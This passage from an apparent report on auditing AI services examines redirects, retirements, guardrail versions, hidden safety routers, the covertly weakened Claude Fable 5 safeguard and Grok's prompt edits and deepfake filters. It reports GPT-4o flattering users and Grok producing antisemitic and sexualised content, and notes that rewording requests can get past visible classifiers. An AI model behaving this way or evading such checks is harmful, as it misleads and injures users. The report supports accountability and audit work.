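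A change to the API can also prevent an exact repeat of an audit. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API, and requests that include it now return an error. Older versions of the API already rejected any non-default temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models. An auditor who had set the temperature to zero to reduce random variation would have to alter the test on these models, even if the model and its filters had not changed.

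### Redirects

After a shutdown, requests for the old model fail, so the auditor knows something has changed. A redirect is easier to miss. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and the old name continued to work. Google recorded this in its changelog, so it was not a silent update, but Facchini notes that the response contains no sign of the switch.

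Facchini had tested the older model in September and the newer one, by its own name, in October. In the investment experiment, founders from elite universities had an advantage of 0.41 standard deviations with the first model and 0.61 with the second. Facchini ran each model only once, so part of that difference could be chance. Still, someone who repeated the September test under the original name would have been testing a different model and could easily have reported that gemini-3.7-flash had become more biased.

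Other companies besides Google reuse model names. Abraham and Bucknall point out that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several generations of model. That name contains no version number, so a careful developer would expect the model behind it to change. "Gemini-3.7-flash", by contrast, looks like the name of a particular version, and until October it referred to only one.

### Claude 3 Haiku on two services

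Many companies use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform that hosts models from different developers. Bedrock sets its own retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, on its own service on 20 April 2026. Bedrock kept the model in most of its regions until 10 September, 143 days longer.

Haiku is not the only model whose retirement date depends on the host. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists it as available until January 2027. Bedrock also lists DeepSeek-V3.1 until March 2027, more than ten months after Together AI removed it. Facchini's 2025 audit included DeepSeek-V3.1, and Facchini lost access when Together AI dropped it. The model was still available on Bedrock, though a different host may run it differently.

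Dates can vary even within one cloud company. Claude is available on AWS through Bedrock and through a separate platform that Anthropic operates, and only the second follows Anthropic's schedule. Google Cloud has a similar pair. Anthropic's dates apply on Microsoft's Foundry platform.

Retirement dates can also vary by region. Bedrock withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from most regions in September but kept it running in Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Canada, Zurich and São Paulo. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives 13 November as the end date in those regions, except Canada, where it is 27 November. AWS promises that a model will spend at least six months in its "legacy" stage before removal, but the lifecycle table shows that this stage began in these regions only in mid-October, 31 to 43 days before the end dates. AWS may have considered its March warning to other regions sufficient, but a customer in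 Zurich who relied on the table would have had about a month's notice.

An investigator who knows only a model's name and a date cannot tell whether a company could have been using that model. On 1 October 2026, a request for Claude 3 Haiku would have failed on Anthropic's own service and on Bedrock in Virginia, but not on Bedrock in São Paulo.

The longer overlap on Bedrock may let an auditor repeat a test after Anthropic has retired the model, but AWS restricts access to legacy models. New customers can't start using them, and existing customers may lose access if they make no requests for 15 days. An auditor who tested once a month could therefore be locked out between tests. The price may also rise in the last three months or more of availability.

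The repeated test would also test only the model, not the whole service. In 2025, Anthropic told developers that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform. If so, AWS served the same weights in August that Anthropic had retired in April. But the safety filters are part of the service around the model, and AWS operates Bedrock. If Claude 3 Haiku refused a question on Anthropic's service in March and answered it on Bedrock in August, the auditor couldn't tell from the model's name whether a different filter was responsible.

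AWS changed its policy for models launched from 7 September 2026 onwards. Each model's page now gives its notice period, either six months or 45 days. But for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS's *Model lifecycle* applies OpenAI's own terms, including the exception for safety and compliance.

### Guardrail versions on Amazon Bedrock

AWS also sells a configurable filter, Bedrock Guardrails. Customers can use it with models on Bedrock or, through a separate interface, with models that run elsewhere. Customers choose which content categories to filter and which topics to forbid, and write the message users see when the filter blocks something.

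Customers can save these choices as a version. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* defines a version as a snapshot of the guardrail at a point in time and advises customers to use one in production. Customers can keep several versions, compare how they handle the same prompts, and switch between them. If they also log the version number with every request, they can show years later which of their rules applied to a particular message.

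According to AWS's *View information about guardrail versions*, a request that includes no version number returns the current draft. An investigator who looks up an old version but forgets the number might mistake that draft for the rules in force during the incident. Developers who named no model on OpenAI's endpoint made a similar mistake.

The saved version records the customer's settings, such as whether the hate speech filter is on and how strong it is. AWS's classifier decides whether a sentence is hate speech, and AWS's definition of a version doesn't establish that the classifier is frozen too. If AWS retrained it, version 3 of a company's guardrail could block a sentence in May that it had allowed in April, just as a fixed threshold of 0.5 gave opposite results with OpenAI's two classifiers.

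AWS does give customers some control over larger changes. In 2025, it introduced a "Standard" tier that was better at detecting variations in wording and attempts to manipulate the model, and supported more languages (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). AWS kept the existing filters available as the "Classic" tier. Customers can choose when to adopt the new capabilities and when to stay with what they have (AWS, *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*).

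Offering a new filter as a separate tier is better than replacing the old one overnight, since a customer can test both tiers before switching. But the tier name "Standard" includes no date, so AWS could retrain the classifier several times and the customer's records would still read "Standard, version 3". A customer who needs to show that the filter was the same in April and May should ask AWS to confirm it in writing.

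### Azure's and Google's settings

Microsoft divides the work in a similar way. Azure OpenAI customers choose which of the four severity levels to block, and they can record this setting and leave it unchanged for years. But if Microsoft retrains the classifier and it starts rating a sentence as medium instead of low, a service on the default setting will block that sentence where it used to allow it.

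Small changes are also harder to notice in severity levels than in numerical scores. A developer who rescored an old text on OpenAI's endpoint and got 0.49 instead of the earlier 0.46 would have a hint that something had changed. With only four severity levels, the developer would see no change until the text crossed a boundary, and by then the service might already be treating it differently.

In Google's Gemini API, developers choose how probable harm must be before the service blocks a text, in categories such as harassment and dangerous content. Azure's settings are based on severity instead. For example, a mild insult may be almost certain to count as harassment, while a vague remark may have a small chance of being a serious threat. A company therefore can't copy its "medium" setting from Azure to Google and expect the same results, and an auditor shouldn't treat the two settings as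 equivalent.

Developers using Google's API can send these settings with each request, so a company that stores its requests has a good record of the settings it requested. A developer who leaves them out gets Google's defaults. Facchini treats defaults that differ between versions or platforms as a separate kind of change, and a redirect can expose developers to it even if they do nothing. When Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash in October, a developer who had never specified the safety settings would have received the newer model's defaults. Explicit settings would have avoided that problem, although Google would still have controlled the classifier that estimated the probabilities.

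## Safety routers and hidden safeguards: ChatGPT, Codex and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI gives its moderation classifier a name and a date, so a developer can record which version blocked a comment, but the filters inside a chatbot usually have no public names. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, such a filter changed which model answered a message, or how well it answered, while the screen still showed the model the user had chosen. The cases involved OpenAI's ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

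An intervention is visible if the person affected can see when it is applied to a particular message. A company can publish a general rule, such as "we limit answers on this subject", but the intervention is still invisible if the company doesn't tell people when it applies the rule to them.

### ChatGPT, September 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday and started restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Someone who asked "GPT-4o" the same question every day that week could have received answers from the old version, the new version, the new version with different instructions, and then the old version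 again.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the difference to be subtle. It now promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, subtle or not, and to explain their known limitations. The same post also makes a weaker promise to "try to communicate" subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI made both promises four months before it began talking about a safety router. A user who gets a different model's answer is unlikely to care that a router arguably isn't an update to a model.

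On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said its tests showed that these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. The post gave no start date and did not mention whether users would see a notice.

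On 27 September, a user on X published telemetry, the technical data that accompanies a conversation, which showed that ChatGPT was switching models. The next day, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges. For some messages, the telemetry field for the model that had actually responded read "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. Another field showed that an "auto-switcher" was turned on.

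Lex found that the router switched models after messages with no obvious sign of distress. Lex twice asked the chatbot, which Lex had named Nexus, to shorten an earlier reply. The router sent "Distil that last reply for me" to the selected model, GPT-5, but sent "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" to the safety model. Lex concluded that the router was reacting to emotional or personal language.

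That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The two requests referred to earlier replies, so the router may have been reacting to something else in the conversation, and Lex doesn't report repeating the test. All 48 exchanges also came from one set of conversations. The telemetry is much better evidence that a different model answered than of why it did.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). He wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system, which might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the system worked message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

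Lex went too far in calling this a contradiction of the earlier post, since OpenAI had offered acute distress only as an example. Still, few people who read that post would have expected a cheerful compliment to trigger a switch. The September post had also mentioned switching only to reasoning models, while Turley wrote of "a reasoning model or GPT-5".

Being able to ask which model is active doesn't help much, because the user first has to suspect a switch. Each message is also routed separately, so the model that answers the question may not be the one that answered the previous message. Lex found that questions about the chatbot's persona could trigger the router, so asking might even cause a switch.

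The technology news site The Decoder reported that users got no notification. It also said users had found a second destination, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", apparently for requests that might involve something illegal. According to Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, subscribers could not turn the routing off, and one complained that the menu for choosing a model had become "basically UI theater".

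Discretion is defensible here because a person in crisis may get a better answer from a stricter model, and a banner saying that software has classified them as distressed could make things worse. But an auditor who selected GPT-4o that week and sent it messages about self-harm might have published the safety model's replies as GPT-4o's. Although OpenAI had described the plan in public, neither of its statements gave the router's version or start date, so this was a silent update.

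OpenAI later removed the model router for free users and for subscribers paying $5 a month, and sent all their requests to GPT-5.2 Instant. According to The Decoder, this also ended the forwarding of messages that showed psychological distress. OpenAI justified the change with benchmarks on which GPT-5.2 Instant matched or beat the company's reasoning models in most areas of safety, including mental health. If those results hold up in real conversations, the change made users no less safe. Which model handled a distressed message now depends on the date and the user's subscription, and both could matter in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and self-harm.

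### Codex, February 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level could, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI therefore added several layers of safeguards.

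Fortune (2026) reported at the time that OpenAI was restricting high-risk cybersecurity uses and starting a trusted-access programme for vetted professionals. Users who followed the launch would therefore have expected some restrictions, but probably in the form of refusals. Some of them instead got an ordinary-looking answer from an older model.

On 12 February, a subscriber who had been using Codex since the morning noticed that it had become much slower and felt very different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and posted a line from the log in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The subscriber had been using GPT-5.3-Codex, but the response's "model" field read "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11".

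This is the full name of a dated snapshot, so the log recorded exactly which model had answered, but not why. The same line marks the request as completed and shows no error. A testing script that checked only for errors would have accepted the answer as GPT-5.3-Codex's, and a researcher running a coding benchmark that afternoon might have concluded that the new model was getting worse.

Classifiers that looked for suspicious cyber activity caused the rerouting. According to company instructions reproduced in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, users could verify their identity to regain access to the model. OpenAI also planned to add notifications of rerouting to every version of Codex, so at least some versions evidently did not have them yet. The statement doesn't include the number of affected users or an estimate of how many flags were mistaken. The subscriber on Hacker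 News verified their identity but later reported that the rerouting had returned.

The classifiers made some mistakes. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (April 2026), a guide for developers, points to dozens of complaints on the project's public issue tracker. One person was flagged during a machine-learning competition, and another while reorganising the interface of a video downloader that used the person's own cookies. These complaints can't show how often the classifiers were wrong, because people whose requests went through had no reason to write in. OpenAI staff replied to one report that it would help them tune the classifier. If they then adjusted it, the same request could have gone to GPT-5.2 one week and GPT-5.3-Codex the next.

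According to the guide, by April Codex displayed a notice when it rerouted a request, and the model field still recorded the switch. OpenAI could also reroute everything from an account with repeated flags until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. An audit's results could therefore depend on the order of its requests. Suppose an auditor sends 50 suspicious requests followed by 50 harmless ones. The suspicious requests could trigger an account restriction, so that GPT-5.2 answers all the harmless ones. If the auditor sent the harmless requests first, GPT-5.3-Codex might answer them.

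The guide suggests checking for rerouting by sending a trivial command and reading the model field in the reply. This should reveal a restriction on the whole account, but not whether Codex rerouted one suspicious request an hour earlier, because a trivial command gives the classifier nothing to flag. An auditor therefore needs to save the model field from every response.

OpenAI's API could respond to a suspicious request with the error code "cyber_policy" instead of an answer from another model. This is easier to audit because nobody would mistake an error for an answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes the same code for its newer cyber models and notes that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex. If an organisation doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation's access, so one tester could lock out their colleagues.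 The model an alias points to can also depend on the access OpenAI has approved. Two auditors could therefore request the same alias on the same day and reach different models.

OpenAI has since changed what users see. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a help page from 2026, describes an automated check that may delay a response. If the check finds that the response is safe, the user gets it; otherwise the product may withhold it. An earlier version of the page quotes a notice that offers to retry with a faster model and warns that this model may be less capable, so the user decides whether to switch. OpenAI also lists the wording of an older banner, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which did not tell users which model was answering them.

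### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's output to train another model). It promised to tell users whenever this happened.

The 319-page system card described a further safeguard without such a notice. It applied to requests about frontier LLM development, such as building the infrastructure used to train large language models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful and not tell the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the original passage, which names three methods:

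- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are numbers added to the model's internal activations as it works, which push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small number of weights, often in a separate add-on, and leaves the rest of the model alone.

The log that exposed the Codex rerouting would probably not have exposed Fable 5's safeguard. Fable 5 did not hand the request to another model, so a field naming the model would presumably still have read "Fable 5". A user could have noticed a bad answer, but models also give bad answers without a safeguard. To detect it, an outsider would have needed to compare many answers statistically.

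Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The first figure is an average that includes customers who never ask about training language models, so the rate at the affected organisations would be higher. If those organisations accounted for 0.1 percent of traffic, Anthropic would be weakening three in ten of their answers. AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, which would lower that share, but it could still be far above 0.03 percent.

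*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers began to object within hours. Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. In the apps, users would see which model had answered. The API would return a reason for each refusal or, if the developer had chosen automatic fallback, record the switch in the response. Developers can save either record for each request, which they could not do with the original safeguard.

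### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard, and why critics objected

Anthropic had separate arguments for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It wanted the restriction because Fable 5 might help other companies build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the safeguard would enforce that rule against the people most willing to break it.

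*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement containing Anthropic's argument for secrecy. If a developer asks for help with a training pipeline and sees a notice that Opus has answered, they can reword the request until the notice disappears. A visible classifier must therefore be broad enough to catch the rewordings too, so it also catches more innocent requests. Without a notice, the developer can't easily tell which wording worked, so Anthropic can use a narrower classifier. Anthropic wrote that this had allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives.

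This argument is stronger than most of the critics acknowledged, and the reversal probably did have a downside. Anthropic's spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. But a hidden safeguard works best on people who don't know about it, and Anthropic had announced this one. A rival laboratory could have sent the same task in ten different wordings, graded the answers and worked out which wordings to avoid. A graduate student caught by mistake would have been less likely to do this.

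The claim of very few false positives is also hard to check. Codex users who noticed a mistake could report it, and OpenAI could use the reports to improve its classifier. Fable 5 users would not have known there was anything to report. Anthropic could review a sample of flagged requests, but outsiders would have had to trust its result.

Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models and writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, however annoying, but called a model that became less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade requests about AI research, which is close to what the company did two days later. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote in Interconnects that it did not fully repair trust.

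Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He said this would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, worried about the effect on researchers who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. It's unclear how many of them the safeguard would have affected, given its narrow stated targets. Making the safeguard visible doesn't resolve any of these objections, because Fable 5 still won't do the restricted work.

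### Disclosing a rule and disclosing a decision

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the original safeguard in the system card, which allowed critics to object on the first day. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, had to piece together much of what they knew about the router from telemetry. When a company publishes a rule, people can debate its merits and a regulator can ask how the company enforces it.

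The original card doesn't tell users whether Anthropic has applied the rule to them. An engineer who has read it might ask Fable 5 forty questions about training infrastructure and later find that six of the answers are wrong. Anthropic may have weakened all six, or none, and it may also have made some of the other 34 less helpful. The engineer therefore has a reason to distrust all forty. If Anthropic had marked the answers it weakened, the engineer could have taken those questions elsewhere and trusted the rest as much as before.

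The Codex rerouting had nearly the opposite fault. OpenAI recorded the decision in each response, where a user who knew where to look could find it, but did not record the reason. Even the later notices did not identify the classifier version. Someone appealing a flag needs to know about the decision, and an auditor repeating the test also needs to know which classifier made it.

Anthropic's argument about probing applies only to what users see when a safeguard acts. A provider can hide the safeguard's decision from a possible attacker and still store it, with the classifier's version, for an investigator to read later. The public statements about these three cases don't describe any such record that outsiders could consult.

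### What the revised system card keeps and loses

Anthropic also had to revise the system card. The current version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), still has 9 June on its cover, followed by a changelog with entries for 11 and 25 June. The table compares the current description of the safeguard with the passage Willison preserved.

| | Original card | Revised card |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged request | Fable 5 gives a less effective answer | Opus answers in the apps; the API blocks by default |
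| Notice to the user | None | The model that answered, or a reason for the refusal |
| Method | Prompt modification, steering vectors or fine-tuning | Classifiers that trigger a fallback |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic, under 0.1% of organisations | No figure given with the description |

The changelog is useful because it records that Anthropic replaced an earlier safeguard, lists the affected sections and links to the company's announcement. But it doesn't reproduce the old text, so a reader who wants the three methods or the traffic estimate has to find a copy elsewhere. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, because it was "no longer relevant". That is true for someone using Fable 5 today, but the footnote may be the most relevant one in the document for someone investigating an answer from 10 June.

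The 25 June entry is a better example to follow. It records that Anthropic corrected its summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card, so readers can tell from the entry alone what the earlier wording was.

Some information about the original safeguard survives in a section on the model's welfare, where Anthropic describes the safeguard as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, the version of the model without Fable's extra safeguards. The safeguard that Anthropic launched did not increase the signs of distress. Anthropic deliberately kept this passage and marked it as describing the earlier safeguard. It could have done the same with the description of how the safeguard worked.

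Researchers who cite the card should give the date of the revision as well as the date on the cover. "The system card of 9 June 2026" could refer to any of three documents, which differ on how Fable 5 handled a question about chip design.

### How an API audit can miss the app's safeguards

The card also shows how much a test result can depend on the filters around a model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent, Fable 5 scored 84.3 and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but in 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts, a safety classifier stopped the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable 5's score therefore partly measures Opus 4.8's work. If Anthropic loosened the classifier, the score could rise with no change to either model.

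An outside tester can count the affected attempts and report them separately, as Anthropic did, because the fallback is visible. A tester who measured Fable 5's skill at building training infrastructure on 9 June could not have done this, because there were no visible fallbacks to count.

The system prompt can make an even larger difference. Before the launch, Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. For example, it more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, which are clinically contested, and offered diagnoses that the user had not mentioned. Anthropic addressed much of this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer chat service. The table shows the share of long test conversations in which each model behaved appropriately throughout.

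| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±9) |

An auditor who tested these models through the API, as most researchers do because it is easier to automate, would probably rank Fable 5 last of the three, although it ranks first on claude.ai. The margins of error are wide enough that neither ranking is certain, but the gap between Fable 5's two scores is far too large to be due to chance. An auditor who published the 58 percent figure as a finding about "Claude" would badly misdescribe what people get in the app.

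A company that builds a counselling service on the API doesn't automatically get the claude.ai system prompt, so it can learn little about its own service from the 96 percent figure. Anthropic encourages such developers to add comparable safeguards. An auditor would have to test the finished service with the developer's own instructions in place.

Researchers can match the app more closely by adding Anthropic's public system prompt to their API requests and recording the prompt's date. The match would still be incomplete, since the app may also supply memory, search results or other filters. Anthropic says the prompt helped less with the model's tendency to endorse self-harm as an effective way of coping, and the company is considering addressing that through training.

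An API audit can also miss later changes to the system prompt. In conversations about eating disorders, the claude.ai prompt tells Fable 5 to recommend a working helpline, because the model may otherwise recommend one that has closed. If someone removed that instruction by accident, people using the app could start getting the closed helpline's number. An auditor who tested the model through the API, with no system prompt, would see no change.

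## Grok, X and ChatGPT: reconstructing incidents after the rules have changed

Unlike an auditor who misses a change to a system prompt, people who investigate a harmful event can seldom run the test again, because the company may have changed the rules within hours, often in response to the event. They need to find out which rules applied at the time, and they need a record that someone outside the company can check.

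### Grok's system prompt, May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People on X, Musk's social network, can mention it in a post and get a public reply. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the bot's system prompt. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, the company said the edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

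Few companies publish the time of an edit, as xAI did, but the time it gave, 3:15 a.m. Pacific Standard Time, is ambiguous because California was on daylight time in May. The edit happened at 11:15 UTC if xAI meant standard time literally, or at 10:15 UTC if it meant the local time in California. An investigator with a strange reply from 10:40 UTC couldn't tell whether Grok wrote it before or after the edit.

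The statement also left out the wording of the edit and when xAI undid it. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem ended after a few hours, and that xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had such access or why nobody noticed at first. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person bypassed xAI's existing review process. In February, xAI had blamed another unauthorised change when Grok ignored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

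xAI's explanation may be entirely true, but only xAI could confirm it. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was to blame. With the text of the edit, outsiders could at least have tried it on the model.

xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised a changelog, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

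The published prompts were soon useful, but also misleading. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Anyone could see on GitHub that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction, and many people assumed it had caused the posts.

Four days later, xAI gave a different explanation, saying that an update late on 7 July to code upstream of the bot had restored old instructions it no longer meant to use. One was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led it to copy extremist users. According to xAI, the update was active for 16 hours and had nothing to do with the underlying language model. Both sets of instructions may have contributed, but someone who relied on GitHub alone would have missed the set that xAI considered decisive.

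### What a public prompt history proves

GitHub links each saved change, or commit, to the previous one in a hash chain, so anyone who keeps a copy can later prove that xAI published a particular text, even if the company rewrites the commit history. The dates are weaker evidence, because whoever makes a commit can set its date, and xAI could publish a prompt hours after starting to use it.

The GitHub history also doesn't show which prompt produced a given reply. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited X's published code, point out that outsiders cannot confirm that disclosed code is the code that runs. Someone who repeated the May edit today could change the live prompt without changing the public copy, and GitHub would still show the approved version.

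A company could fix part of this by storing the prompt's commit identifier with every reply. That would not have been enough in July, because the harmful instructions came through other code. An investigator would have needed the complete text that xAI's software assembled and sent to the model. The prompt history also omits the model's weights, any classifiers and the image filters. Of these, the image filters mattered most in Grok's next scandal.

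### Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

In late 2025, people on X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, a figure the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample. On 7 January 2026, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still making sexualised images of women and minors. X then announced a series of restrictions.

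| Date | Restriction | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could get images by mentioning Grok in a post | Paying subscribers; Grok's separate app and website |
| 14 January | The Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user | Grok's separate app and website |
| 14 January | On X, Grok would not generate such images in countries where they are illegal | Other countries; the separate app and website |

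On 10 January, a tester who asked for an image in a post on X from a free account would have been refused. Another tester with a paid account, or with the Grok app, could have got the image that same afternoon. After 14 January, the result could also depend on the country. If a tester reports only that "Grok refused", readers can't tell which rule produced the refusal. The report should also include the time, country, account type and product used.

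Outside tests soon showed that the restrictions had gaps. Reporters at the Guardian used the separate version of Grok to turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and posted a video on X. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves and each other, and often told Grok that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January.

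The filter failed often in both rounds of tests, but the fall in the success rate from 82 to 67 percent does not establish that xAI tightened it in between. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, and the two rounds also used different prompts.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com in June. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly. The images could predate the restrictions, however, so their presence on the site in June doesn't prove that the filter failed that month. To distinguish a failure to block new images from a failure to delete old ones, an investigator needs to know when Grok generated each image and which filter version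 checked it.

X and xAI presumably have some of that information. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. Such an order can protect evidence before anyone knows which parts will matter, but it can't recover a filter setting that nobody recorded.

X's own risk reports are little help to investigators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X has published three annual reports, none of which mentioned Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that they should have, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. A proper assessment would have given investigators a dated account of which safeguards X thought it had.

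The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. X's duty to keep documents under the Commission's January order will end within weeks unless the Commission extends the order. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, also opened an investigation in January and could fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In the United States, two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI chatbot Grok* (2026). The attorneys general argue that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. To test that argument, the courts will need to know which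 safeguards existed at launch, not just which ones X added in January.

### Grok as a moderator on X

Grok can also help decide which posts people see. X has published part of the code that selects and ranks posts, and Bekavac and Mayer audited the version released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They could trace no further at 13 points, where the code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not published.

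Bekavac and Mayer also checked whether the published product still uses each piece of code. X had left a lot of old code in place, including 36 references to settings that no longer exist in the repository. Without this check, they would have reported mechanisms that X had already abandoned. Someone investigating an old incident could easily make the opposite mistake and ignore code that is unused today but was running at the time.

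In the 2023 release, X used conventional classifiers for safety decisions. One of them sorted abusive posts into eight categories, and X published its training code but not its weights or data. A researcher who obtained the weights and data could have studied how it classified posts. In the 2025 release, none of the published pipelines calls that classifier. Instead, the code can attach 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post, and four filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

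Outsiders can read the code that lets X remove a post labelled "spam", but not the Grok prompt or the definition of spam that determine which posts get that label. In the published code, the Grok annotations and all four filters are switched off by default, and X sets the real values elsewhere. The audit therefore shows that X built this system, but not that it was running on a particular day. X also kept some of its safety labels from 2023, so the replacement was only partial.

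Bekavac and Mayer argue that Grok's moderation decisions would not be reproducible even if X published the model's prompts and weights. Unlike a conventional classifier, which gives the same post the same score every time, a language model may give a different label when someone runs it again. X runs Grok once on each post and stores the label, so the original decision is fixed, but an auditor who repeats the process may get a different label.

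This is slightly overstated as a general claim about language models, because a company can often make a model repeat its output by using the same weights, software, hardware and random seed. But X would have to record and release all of those, and auditors would need to set up the same system, so the argument holds in practice.

Suppose Grok labels a borderline post "violent" in 60 of every 100 runs. An investigator who runs it once and gets "not violent" learns very little. After a hundred runs, the investigator knows that Grok could easily have called the post violent, but not which label it gave at the time of the incident. Establishing that requires the stored label, though prompts and weights are useful for judging whether the filter is fair or accurate.

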